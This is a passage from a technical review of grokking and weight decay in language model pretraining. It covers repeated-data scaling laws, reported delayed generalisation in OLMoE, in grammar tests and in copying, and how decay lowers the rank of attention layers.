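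If training for a single pass over the data prevents a memorised solution from forming, repeating the data should change the effect of weight decay. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its ordinary language models converged faster without weight decay when all 96 billion tokens were new. When the same kind of model was trained for 96 passes over 1 billion tokens, removing weight decay severely worsened both the validation loss and the benchmark results.

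The total number of tokens was the same, so the length of training can't explain the difference. The parameter norm can't explain it either, because it rose in both cases without weight decay. A large norm evidently did harm only when the data repeated.

The same comparison on diffusion language models supports this reading. These models learn by filling in randomly masked tokens, so each pass over a text gives the model a different prediction task. Removing weight decay made them only slightly worse, even over 96 passes. Decay seems to matter most when a model trains on exactly the same prediction task repeatedly.

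### How much weight decay repeated data require

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how best to train when text is limited but computing power is not. They trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual λ of 0.1, adding passes or parameters eventually raised the validation loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned λ, the learning rate and the number of passes together for each model size. The last column below is the product of the peak learning rate, λ and the approximate number of steps, the same measure of total decay as before.

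| Parameters | Passes | Peak learning rate | Best λ | Total decay (η × λ × steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 | about 30 |
| 300 million | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 | about 60 |
| 600 million | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | about 20 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | about 20 |

The best λ was up to 32 times the usual value, and larger models now always did better. The total decay in these runs was close to that of the modular-addition run, which had a product of 40. The best 300-million-parameter run with λ = 0.1 had a product of only about 0.6.

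Repeated data also seem to require more decay than the effective learning rate alone would justify. The 300-million-parameter model processed about 3.2 billion tokens in its 16 passes. For that many fresh tokens, the law of Bergsma and colleagues would give a product of about 3, whereas 60 worked best here. This comparison is rough because it applies their law slightly outside the range they tested, but it agrees with the image experiments of D'Angelo and colleagues, in which decay improved test error only when images repeated.

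These results also cast doubt on Zhu and colleagues' finding that larger models have a larger critical dataset size. That finding was based on IMDB models trained with very weak weight decay, and Kim and colleagues warn that larger models can look worse on limited data simply because their weight decay is untuned.

The loss curves of the strongly decayed runs look a little like grokking. With λ = 1.6, the loss of the 300-million-parameter model fell slowly at first and then quickly near the end, dropping below that of the run with λ = 0.1. Unlike in grokking, though, the training loss followed the same pattern as the validation loss. GPT-2 behaved similarly in a single pass, which D'Angelo and colleagues explained by step sizes. The same explanation probably applies here, since the learning rate fell to zero by the end of each run.

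A larger set of experiments puts numbers on the trade-off. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens and for up to 16 passes. They describe the final loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

where N is the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes after the first. The first three terms treat repeated tokens as if they were new. E is the level that the loss would approach with unlimited parameters and data. The last term is the cost of overfitting, which grows with each repetition and with the size of the model relative to its data.

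They fitted this formula separately for four values of λ. The last column gives the overfitting penalty, calculated from each fit, for a 250-million-parameter model trained for eight passes over 100 million tokens.

| λ | E (fitted to one-pass runs) | P | Overfitting cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.0231 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 0.0129 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 2.05 | 0.0071 | 0.12 |
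| 3.0 | 2.79 | 0.0008 | 0.01 |

Strong decay therefore raises the loss when data are plentiful and lowers it when they repeat. With 250 million unique tokens, the fitted law implies that the standard setting, λ = 0.1, should give the lower loss up to a crossover at about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations of training, after which λ = 1.0 should do better. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model that the law predicted to be best for each setting. Near the crossover the two did about equally well. With about three times as much computation, the perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 23.1 with λ = 0.1 and 20.3 with λ = 1.0.

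The crossover comes at a smaller compute budget when data are scarcer. With 100 million unique tokens, λ = 1.0 overtakes λ = 0.5 at 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, compared with 1.4 × 10¹⁹ for 400 million. The strongest setting, λ = 3.0, is never best for 400 million tokens within the range of budgets considered.

One weakness is that the learning rate was the same for every λ. Changing λ also changes the effective learning rate, so part of the harm from strong weight decay in one-pass training may come from an unsuitable effective learning rate.

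### Removing memorised structure or only limiting overfitting

Weight decay clearly helps when data repeat, but these studies don't show that it replaces memorised answers with rules, as it does in modular addition. They all measured losses and benchmark scores, and none examined circuits.

However, repeating text can restore condition 1 without restoring condition 2, which requires the memorised and general solutions to reach the same training loss. In modular addition they do, so the network can drop its memorised answers without fitting the data any worse. With ordinary text, though, a model that has memorised a news article can predict its exact wording, which even someone who understands the article perfectly can't do. Memorising repeated text therefore reaches a lower training loss than any general solution.

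Weight decay can then shrink the norm only by worsening the fit, and λ determines how far it does so. In modular addition, by contrast, Varma and colleagues found that λ hardly affected which solution the model ended up with. Lovelace and colleagues report what looks like a trade-off, with the overfitting coefficient P falling smoothly as λ rose, by a factor of 29 over the whole range. They suggest that strong decay reduces a model's effective capacity, which would mean decay limits how much the model stores in the first place.

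This evidence isn't conclusive, because many of the runs were short relative to the time decay needs. For 16 passes over 100 million tokens, the product of learning rate, λ and steps was about 0.5 with λ = 0.1 and 15 with λ = 3.0. The modular-addition network generalised when this product reached about 10. If memorised answers were slowly being replaced, a larger λ would have replaced more of them by the end of training, and P would also have fallen smoothly.

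Kim and colleagues' experiments with ensembles, groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged, are more informative. In nearly every case, the members of the best ensembles were trained with half the weight decay and twice as many passes over the data as the best single model. Each member was more overfitted than a good single model would be, yet together they predicted new text better. Averaging would not produce the rule in toy networks that have only memorised, because their answers to unseen sums are essentially arbitrary. The overfitted language models must therefore already have contained useful general structure, along with memorised detail that differed between models and partly cancelled out in the average.

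Kim and colleagues' distillation experiments, in which a new model learns from text generated by an existing one, support the same conclusion. When they mixed the original 200 million tokens with generated text in a ratio of one to nine, the best λ returned to 0.1, although the model still made 16 passes over the original text. If general solutions needed strong decay to displace memorised ones, this model should have needed it too. A large supply of varied text seems to have made strong decay unnecessary.

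These results fit ordinary overfitting better than grokking. A language model trained on repeated text learns general patterns and memorises details at the same time, and weight decay limits how much detail it memorises. A skill with an exact rule could still behave like modular addition inside such a run, but an average over all tokens would hide it. Researchers could test this by training models on repeated text that includes a known number of sums, varying λ, and tracking both accuracy on new sums and the circuit that produces the answers.

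### Whether scarce data are bringing back the toy conditions

Developers may soon have to repeat data more often, so a future model might see much of its text several times. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year while the supply of web text grows by 3%. Lovelace and colleagues note that developers already filter web text heavily, repeat selected high-quality parts and finish training on specialised collections.

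Several passes are far fewer than the 40,000 in the modular-addition run, and the scaling studies give little reason to expect anything similar. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) estimated how much a repeated token is worth compared with a new one, using models with 14 to 600 million parameters and tuned weight decay. Repeated text lost its value faster in larger models and in models trained on more tokens per parameter. According to the paper's fitted formula, endless repetition would be worth at most about four additional corpora of new text for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, and about a fifth of a corpus for one with 32 billion parameters and 500 tokens per parameter.

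The second figure extrapolates far beyond the models they trained, so only the direction is reliable. Qin and colleagues conclude that the common advice to make about four passes holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger or more thoroughly trained models should be trained with fewer. Under the law of Lovelace and colleagues, developers with more than a certain budget should likewise use extra computation for a larger model and make fewer passes.

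Larger models trained on a fixed supply of text would also resemble toy networks in having spare capacity. Kim and colleagues' largest model had about seven parameters per token. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could have stored the unpredictable part of its training text about five times over. Capacity limits would then put little pressure on the model to find general solutions, and preventing memorisation would depend more on weight decay. Developers would also have a reason to use values of λ close to those in toy experiments.

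The toy conditions are most likely to recur in mathematics and code. Lovelace and colleagues list both among the fields where suitable text is especially scarce. Both also contain many exact rules, so a general solution can sometimes fit the training examples as well as a memorised one. Kim and colleagues tested repetition in mathematics by continuing the pretraining of an existing model. An ensemble trained with several passes over 4 billion tokens of mathematical text did better than a standard run on the full 73 billion. They judged the models by benchmark scores, which can't be used to tell whether the models had learned procedures or stored more worked examples.

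## Reports of grokking during language model pretraining

Three research groups report delayed generalisation during language model pretraining and compare it to grokking. In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, the published version of their OLMoE study, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) compare passages from the pretraining text with benchmark questions. Muckatira and colleagues compare grammar examples. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) study how a model learns to repeat text from earlier in its input.

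Each study uses a different substitute for training and validation accuracy:

| Report | Model | What counts as fitting | What counts as generalising | Weight decay varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | OLMoE, 7 billion parameters | The loss on a passage stays low and close to its final value | The model keeps answering related benchmark questions correctly | No |
| Muckatira and colleagues | 35, 60 and 130 million parameters | 80% accuracy on sentence pairs whose key phrase occurs in the training text | 80% accuracy on the other sentence pairs | No |
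| Lv and colleagues | 162 million parameters | The overall training loss levels off | The model copies random strings from its input | Yes, one run with λ = 0.1 |

Only Muckatira and colleagues use the same task and scoring for both tests. In the other two studies, the second test differs from the first and may be harder, which alone could explain a delay.

### Benchmark gains after the loss has settled

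Li and colleagues used ten checkpoints of OLMoE, from training step 5,000 to step 1,100,000. For each of four fields (mathematics, code, commonsense and organic chemistry), they took 10,000 passages from the pretraining text and compared them with benchmark questions.

They count a passage as memorised once its loss falls below a threshold ε and within 0.05 of its final value, and stays there. They chose ε for each field so that 20–25% of the passages met this criterion before the last checkpoint. For chemistry, they tried values from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model gives the correct next token a probability of only about 14% (as a geometric average), whereas a toy network that has memorised its training set is nearly certain of every answer. "Memorised" here means that the model predicts a passage fairly well and has stopped improving on it.

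OLMoE's checkpoints do not follow instructions well, so Li and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each one before testing it. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for three passes over a set of practice problems or instructions. Muckatira and colleagues object that this makes it unclear whether the changes come from pretraining alone. Every checkpoint for a given field received the same fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone can't explain why later checkpoints did better. But it could make progress look more sudden if a model needs a certain amount of ability before brief fine-tuning helps it. Muckatira and colleagues also object that Li and colleagues define grokking by the training loss and have no validation split, so they never compare seen with unseen examples of the same kind.

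Benchmark accuracy began to rise steadily only after the loss on many passages had settled, and it did so at different times in different fields. Mathematics and code required many more settled passages than commonsense and chemistry. Li and colleagues call this "local" grokking, because there is no single moment at which the whole model memorises or generalises. They then paired groups of passages with groups of related questions, and report these delays for mathematics:

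| Step at which the passages settled | Step from which the model answered the questions reliably | Lag in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

### How sorting and matching could create the lag

To build these pairs, Li and colleagues grouped the passages by the step at which their loss settled. They grouped the questions by the step from which the model answered them correctly, allowing at most one later error. They then measured how similar the groups were in meaning and chose the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.

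Sorting questions by the step at which the model began to answer them reliably guarantees a sudden rise in each group's accuracy, even if accuracy over all the questions rises smoothly. For example, if a group contains only questions that the model began to answer reliably at step 490,000, its accuracy must be lower before that step and high afterwards.

Matching can then produce a lag even if the paired groups are unrelated. Suppose the passages and the questions each fall into nine groups, one for every checkpoint from step 5,000 to step 980,000. Every step then occurs once on each side, so the lags of all nine pairs must average zero. But Li and colleagues focus on passages that settled early, because these leave more checkpoints to study, and an early passage group can be paired with a much later question group but not a much earlier one. For the four passage groups in the table, random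 matching would give an average lag of about 305,000 steps, or 366,000 if there were also a group of questions for the last checkpoint. The reported lags average 335,000.

Chance is a weaker explanation for the order of the pairs. The later a group of passages settled, the later the model mastered the matching questions, and only one in 24 random matchings of four groups would produce this order. But a model may well learn similar passages and questions in a similar order, so the shared order does not establish a delay between them. The four pairs also come from only one of the four fields.

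Researchers could test for a delay by shuffling the matching many times and comparing the resulting lags with the real lags of all the pairs, including any negative ones. Li and colleagues varied ε and the margin of 0.05 to check their findings about the model's internal routing, but not to check the lags.

### Expert pathways that become more alike

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has a router that selects which of the layer's subnetworks, called experts, process a token. For each passage, Li and colleagues listed each layer's experts from most to least used, stopping once the listed experts accounted for 70% of the routing weight. They joined the lists from all layers to form the passage's pathway. The distance between two pathways is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. For example, turning 3, 1, 5 into 3, 5 takes one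 deletion.

Early in training, most passages took nearly the same pathway, so the distances between pathways were small. The distances grew as training went on, then shrank again among passages whose loss had already settled. This is the most interesting result for simplicity pressure because complexity rises and then falls, as it does in modular addition, while the loss barely changes. However, the change in distance is small. Averaged over all fields, it stayed between roughly 525 and 555. Pathways converged most in the early layers and diverged in the last layer.

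A second measure, pathway consistency, compares the experts that a passage uses in neighbouring layers. Li and colleagues correlated both measures with benchmark accuracy across checkpoints:

| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Commonsense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
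| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

Under their formula, smoother routes have lower consistency scores, so the positive correlations support their claim only if the table reverses the sign.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Li and colleagues included only checkpoints from after accuracy began to rise steadily, which leaves very few. For mathematics and chemistry, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy is 0.9487, the value that four checkpoints with one tie would give. With four points, unrelated numbers produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.95 about 5% of the time. Two quantities that change steadily during training will also correlate strongly even if they are unconnected.

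Li and colleagues did rule out some simpler explanations. Pathways for mathematics did not steadily converge with those for code, so training was not just making all routes alike. How evenly the model used its experts explained only about 6% of the variation in pathway distance. They also trained nanoMoE, a second model with 55 million parameters, on about 25 billion tokens and found similar trends without fine-tuning it. This answers the part of the objection about LoRA that concerns pathways, but the lags in mathematics still depend on fine-tuned models.

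Their theory is less relevant to OLMoE. They prove that an upper bound on a one-layer model's error falls as its routing becomes simpler. But the proof assumes that the router stays fixed while the experts train, so it can't explain why the routes change.

More similar pathways could mean that OLMoE reuses the same computations for related passages, which would be a form of compactness. But each expert is a network with many neurons, and two passages can activate quite different neurons in the same expert.

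### Grammar examples with and without exposure

Muckatira and colleagues avoid most of these problems by testing one skill in one way. They trained small language models on web text for 2,000 steps, saving them every 100, and tested them on sentence pairs from the BLiMP benchmark. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, as in "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

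For each pair, they identified a critical phrase that contains the difference and the words needed to judge it, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". A pair counts as exposed if either version appears word for word in the training text, and unexposed otherwise. The lag is the number of steps from when the exposed pairs reach 80% accuracy to when the unexposed pairs do.

BLiMP has 67 sets of sentence pairs. Muckatira and colleagues dropped the sets that the models learned too early or not well enough, those without a short critical phrase, and those with too few exposed pairs. None of these filters required the models to learn the exposed pairs first. Six sets remained, and five of them showed a lag in the 60-million-parameter model, which they trained from three random starting points:

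| Grammatical phenomenon | Lag in steps, by run | Significant runs (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement, set 1 | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner–noun agreement, set 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement, set 1 | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement, set 2 | 300, 900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| Sentences beginning with "there" | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

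In the missing run, accuracy on the unexposed pairs never reached 80%. The p-values come from a permutation test. For each set and run, Muckatira and colleagues randomly divided the pairs into two groups of the original sizes 1,000 times and measured the lag each time. In the significant runs, fewer than 5% of these random splits gave a lag as long as the actual one, so group sizes do not explain the result. A similar test would help settle whether the OLMoE lags are real.

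The models with 35 and 130 million parameters also generally learned the exposed pairs first. On most sets, the smaller of the two reached 80% on unexposed pairs sooner. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may force a small model to find general patterns earlier. But they trained the larger model at half the learning rate, which could have slowed it.

### Word frequency as a rival explanation

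The permutation test shows that the exposed and unexposed pairs differ, but not that exposure causes the difference. Phrases made of common words are more likely to occur in the training text, so the exposed pairs probably contain more common words. To prefer "this sketch" to "this sketches", a model has to learn that "sketches" is plural, and it learns this sooner for common words. The lag could therefore arise even if the model memorised no phrases. Random splits can't rule this out, because they spread common and rare words over both groups.

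The definition of exposure makes this explanation more plausible. A phrase counts as exposed if it occurs anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if the model passes 80% accuracy at step 600 and the phrase first appears at step 1,900. Exposure that late cannot have helped the model reach 80%, but the phrase probably still consists of common words.

Muckatira and colleagues cite a finding that word frequency has only a small effect on grammatical tests in fully trained models. But the effect could be large during the first 2,000 steps and fade later. A better control would compare exposed and unexposed pairs whose words are equally frequent. Researchers could also remove selected phrases from the training text and see whether the model learns those pairs later.

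Even if exposure itself matters, the lag may arise because models learn simple patterns first, as Michaelov and colleagues observed. A model that relies on word pairs would favour "this sketch" if the two words had often appeared together in its training data, and would learn agreement as a general pattern later. Its complexity would then rise during the lag rather than fall.

These models also hadn't come close to fitting their training text. The training loss fell from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000, with no plateau. On the first set for determiner–noun agreement, accuracy at step 100 was 21%, well below chance. The models apparently relied on a misleading cue at first, not on memorised answers.

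### Shorter codes and more dimensions

Muckatira and colleagues report that the "code length" of the critical phrases fell mostly during the lag. This could sound like evidence that the network became simpler, but code length measures the text, not the network. It is

−Σ log₂ p(token | earlier tokens),

which is the number of bits needed to encode the phrase using the model's predictions. If the model gives each of two tokens a probability of 1/4, the phrase takes 4 bits, and if it gives each a probability of 1/2, the phrase takes 2. Code length is therefore the prediction loss in another unit, and a model can lower it by becoming more complicated. To measure the simplicity of the model, one would also have to count the bits needed to describe its weights.

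The study's measurements of internal activations suggest that the representation of grammar became less compact. For each sentence pair, Muckatira and colleagues subtracted the final-layer activations for the ungrammatical sentence from those for the grammatical one. They call the result a concept vector. They then calculated the effective rank of these vectors:

exp(−Σ sₖ log sₖ)

where sₖ is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them. If the vectors vary equally in five directions and in no others, their effective rank is 5. It was higher after generalisation than at step 100 for all five phenomena. In modular addition, the network ended up relying on a few frequencies, whereas here the contrast between right and wrong sentences spread over more directions.

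This does not show that the models as a whole became more complex. Other studies that Muckatira and colleagues cite found that activations can become more compressed after generalisation, so the result depends on which activations are measured. The weights could also become simpler while the activations spread out.

The study offers some support for decomposability. As the models learned a phenomenon, a few attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) attended much more to the word that determines the correct form. For determiner–noun agreement, the share of one head's attention that went to the determiner rose by about 80 percentage points. But attention alone doesn't show whether the model relies on a head, and Muckatira and colleagues did not test this by switching the heads off.

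### Copying random strings

Lv and colleagues trained their model on 40 billion tokens of text and tested whether it could copy from its input. Each test contained 50 sequences of random tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them. The model had to produce the last six tokens of that sequence. Because the tokens were random, it could not have learned the answers from its training text.

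The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at about 15 billion. Models with different batch sizes all learned to copy after about 38,000 updates, although they had processed different numbers of tokens by then. Lv and colleagues see this as another parallel with grokking, because an earlier study had found that the amount of data does not affect the speed of grokking. That finding does not hold for grokking in general, since Power and colleagues found that removing a little data lengthened the delay considerably.

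The delay is between learning to predict ordinary text and learning to copy random strings, which are different tasks. Lv and colleagues address this objection by measuring how much earlier context in a passage improves the model's predictions. This improvement stopped growing after about 1.85 billion tokens, so they infer that the model had finished learning to copy within its training text. However, ordinary text seldom requires a model to reproduce six unpredictable tokens from one of 50 similar sequences, so the model may have learned easy copying first and this harder kind later.

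Their scoring also makes progress look more sudden than it is on single tokens, because an answer counts only if the model copies all six tokens of the ending. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all six right with probability p⁶. That is 12% when p is 0.7, 53% when p is 0.9, and 74% when p is 0.95.

### Abrupt gains without a memorising phase

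Transformers copy largely through induction heads. If the tokens A B occurred earlier and A occurs again, an induction head attends to the B that followed the earlier A and makes the model more likely to predict B. These heads form abruptly, early in pretraining.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models for one pass over a billion tokens and also examined existing models with up to 7 billion parameters. They found that the number of updates before induction heads emerge is about

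e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in a sequence. The size of the model made no significant difference.

By the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads should form after about 780 updates, or 0.4 billion tokens, in the main set-up of Lv and colleagues, which uses batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The surge in copying came after more than 35 times as many tokens, so it probably reflects existing induction heads becoming more reliable or new ones forming in deeper layers, rather than the first induction heads appearing. The two studies also differ on the effect of batch size. By the formula, doubling the batch size should reduce the number of updates by about 23%, but the copying surge came after the same number of updates at every batch size.

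Induction heads show that an ability can appear suddenly without replacing a memorised solution. According to Aoyama and colleagues, the strength of these heads depends on how often pairs of tokens recur within a passage, and none formed when the context was 16 tokens or shorter. They also describe an experiment by Edelman and colleagues in which the rules that generated the sequences changed at every epoch, so the model could not memorise them. The model still learned in distinct stages and formed induction heads.

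A model's grammar can also improve suddenly while its loss is still falling. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, some of its attention heads began to link words to their grammatical neighbours, such as a verb to its object. Accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, rose soon afterwards. As in modular addition, the internal structure appeared before the ability. But the loss dropped steeply during this period, so the model had not already fitted the data when the structure formed.

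Chen and colleagues also measured the intrinsic dimension of the model's representations, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. It fell for most of training but rose between the time the grammatical attention appeared and the time accuracy improved. They call this rise a memorisation phase, meaning that the model was taking in information quickly, not that it was storing particular examples. The long decline might reflect simplicity pressure, but the grammatical ability emerged while this measure of complexity was rising.

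They then tested whether the grammatical attention matters by changing the training loss to discourage or encourage it. After 100,000 steps, discouraging it had lowered BLiMP accuracy from 74% to 67% and raised the loss from 1.77 to 2.02. Encouraging it left BLiMP accuracy at 74% but raised the loss to 2.39. Discouraging it for only the first 3,000 steps lowered the loss slightly, to 1.75, although the advantage faded with longer training. BERT needed this easily recognised structure for grammar, but too much of it made the model worse overall. Mechanisms that people recognise may therefore compete with useful ones that they don't, so better models may not always be easier to understand.

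### Whether weight decay causes the delays

A delay appears whenever a model learns one thing faster than another. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* analyses even the grokking of modular arithmetic by comparing the time a network needs to memorise with the time it needs to generalise. As the modulus increased, fewer model sizes showed a consistent delay. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no model size tested showed a delay in every one of its ten runs.

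Li and colleagues analysed an existing OLMoE training run, so they could not vary the weight decay, which is necessary to link it to a delay. Decay may have had enough time to act in that run. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0002, as in other large open models, the lags in mathematics would correspond to a total decay (learning rate × λ × steps) of between 2.4 and 9.7. The modular-addition network generalised at a total decay of about 10.

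In the grammar study, weight decay had too little time to matter. Muckatira and colleagues do not report their value of λ, but with the usual 0.1 and their highest learning rate of 0.001, the product of the two, summed over all 2,000 steps, would be at most 0.2. During the longest lag, 900 steps, decay alone would shrink a weight by less than 9%, so something else must have produced most of the lag.

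Only Lv and colleagues changed the weight decay. Setting λ to 0.1 raised the final copying accuracy, but they report an earlier surge in accuracy only for dropout, which moved the surge from 15 billion to 10 billion tokens. In toy networks, the delay before grokking is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so stronger decay should have made the surge come earlier if the same mechanism were at work. Weight decay gradually raises the effective learning rate, which may explain the higher final accuracy, since they found that higher learning rates also improved copying. The paper gives the learning rate as 0.1, which is over a hundred times the usual value for AdamW and probably a misprint, so it is unclear how much decay these runs contained.

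None of these experiments tests the suggestion in *Agentic Large Language Models* that grokking could make up for a shortage of text, because the models trained mostly on fresh text and the delays occurred while new data were still arriving.

The grammar test would suit a more direct experiment because it scores exposed and unexposed pairs the same way. Researchers could train copies of one model long enough for weight decay to take effect, vary λ while keeping the effective learning rate equal, and compare exposed and unexposed pairs whose words are equally common. If weight decay drives the change, the lag should shrink as λ increases. If the lag instead reflects how often certain words appear in training, it should disappear once word frequencies are matched.

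## Whether training makes language models' weights simpler

Condition 5 of the toy-model argument is that the solution with the lower norm is also compact and decomposable. Researchers can test compactness on its own by measuring how few numbers are needed to describe a network's weights. In language models with up to 4 billion parameters, stronger weight decay makes part of the attention layers more compact. But the effect can be very small at the usual weight decay of λ = 0.1, and rank measurements do not show the late simplification seen when toy networks grok.

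### What each measure of simplicity leaves out

The parameter norm is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of a transformer's complexity, because normalisation layers let many weights shrink without changing what the model computes. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason not to rely on it. A weight between 0 and M that matters only to a precision of δ can hold log₂(M/δ) bits, and weight decay limits M but not δ. For example, a weight between 0 and 1 that matters to three decimal places holds about 10 bits. Shrinking its range to 0.1 reduces this by 3.3 bits, but if the network then uses a fourth decimal place, the weight holds about 10 bits again.

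Effective rank, the number of directions a matrix mainly uses, can fall even when a network has discarded nothing. A matrix with ten singular values of 1 has an effective rank of 10. If training raises one of them to 10 and leaves the rest unchanged, the effective rank drops to about 5.7, while the squared norm rises from 10 to 109. Training starts from random matrices with fairly even singular values, so learning almost any strong pattern lowers the effective rank.

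Rank can also be low before a network has learned anything. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) proves this for the activations of randomly initialised networks, using a related measure called stable rank, and reports low values throughout the training of small language models. Low rank is therefore evidence of simplification only when compared with a suitable control, such as the same model trained without decay. It also matters which matrix researchers measure. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) points out that researchers have used "spectral entropy" for both weights and activations. The two need not change together, and in Muckatira and colleagues' grammar study the activations spread over more directions as the models generalised.

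Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero, or that one can set to zero without harming the model's performance. It depends on the choice of axes, since rotating a sparse matrix can make all its entries nonzero.

Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that reproduces the network. It accounts for rank, sparsity and precision together, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Compressing the weights gives an upper bound, which may be far above the true value if the compressor doesn't exploit a pattern in them.

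The local learning coefficient measures how many directions in weight space change the loss. It is defined using the region of weights around a solution where the loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^c, where c is the coefficient. For a single weight with loss w², the region's width is proportional to ε^(1/2), so c = 1/2. With loss w⁴, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), so c = 1/4. A weight that never affects the loss adds nothing to c, so the coefficient reflects redundancy that a parameter count would miss. But it depends on the data used to calculate the loss, and its definition assumes a local minimum, which a language model does not reach during pretraining. Two networks with the same coefficient can also be organised quite differently.

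### Why decay on two multiplied matrices lowers rank

The best argument that weight decay makes language models more compact concerns attention layers. An attention head scores how relevant one token is to another by calculating

xᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q y,

where x and y are the vectors for the two tokens, W_K is the key matrix and W_Q the query matrix. Only the product of the two matrices affects the score. Another pair, the value and projection matrices, determines what information the head passes on, and again only their product matters. Weight decay, however, shrinks each matrix separately.

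Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that a squared penalty on the two factors acts as a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values. For any matrices A and B,

sum of the singular values of ABᵀ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²),

and the two sides are equal if AᵀA = BᵀB, in which case the matrices are balanced. Let G be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the product ABᵀ. Where training with the penalty comes to rest, the gradient and the penalty cancel, so λA = GB and λB = GᵀA. It follows that

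AᵀA = (1/λ)AᵀGB = BᵀB.

Every resting point is therefore balanced, and the penalty there equals λ times the sum of the singular values. The two objectives also have the same local minima if the product's rank is limited to what A and B can represent.

Kobayashi and colleagues also showed that under gradient flow, the difference AᵀA − BᵀB shrinks as e^(−2λt), whatever the loss. The penalty on the sum is therefore relevant to pretraining, since it takes effect long before training converges to a minimum, even in online training, where every batch is new.

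A single direction shows why penalising the sum removes weak patterns. Suppose the data call for a strength s and the network supplies the product ab. It then minimises

½(s − ab)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²).

When a = b, writing u for ab turns this into ½(s − u)² + λu, which is lowest at u = s − λ, or at zero if s is less than λ. With a single weight u, the loss would instead be ½(s − u)² + (λ/2)u², which is lowest at u = s/(1 + λ). The penalty on the product has the same slope however small u is, so it can push u all the way to zero, whereas the slope of the penalty on a single weight shrinks with u, so that penalty makes u smaller but never zero.

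Kobayashi and colleagues worked this out for a two-layer linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. With λ = 0.4 and five patterns in the data, the results are:

| Strength of the pattern in the data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value kept by a product of two matrices | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Singular value kept by a single matrix | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

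The product drops to rank 3, while the single matrix divides every value by 1.4 and keeps rank 5.

The theory is less secure for AdamW. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that if AdamW converges to small enough weights, it reaches the same kind of solution as a squared penalty. But that penalty's strength is proportional to λ times the small constant that prevents division by zero. With λ = 0.1 and the constant of 10⁻⁸ in their language model, the penalty would be around 10⁻⁹, far too weak to remove anything useful. Xie and Li's result for AdamW, a limit on the largest weight, does not favour low rank either.

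Both of those arguments assume that training converges, but pretraining does not converge. Gradient noise keeps Adam's divisor well above the small constant, so the effective penalty should be much stronger than 10⁻⁹. Kobayashi and colleagues also analysed a simplified optimiser with noise, momentum and separate weight decay, in which the imbalance shrinks exponentially until it is about as large as the noise. Experiments are needed to determine whether the effect is large enough to matter in a real language model.

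### Rank and prediction in a small language model

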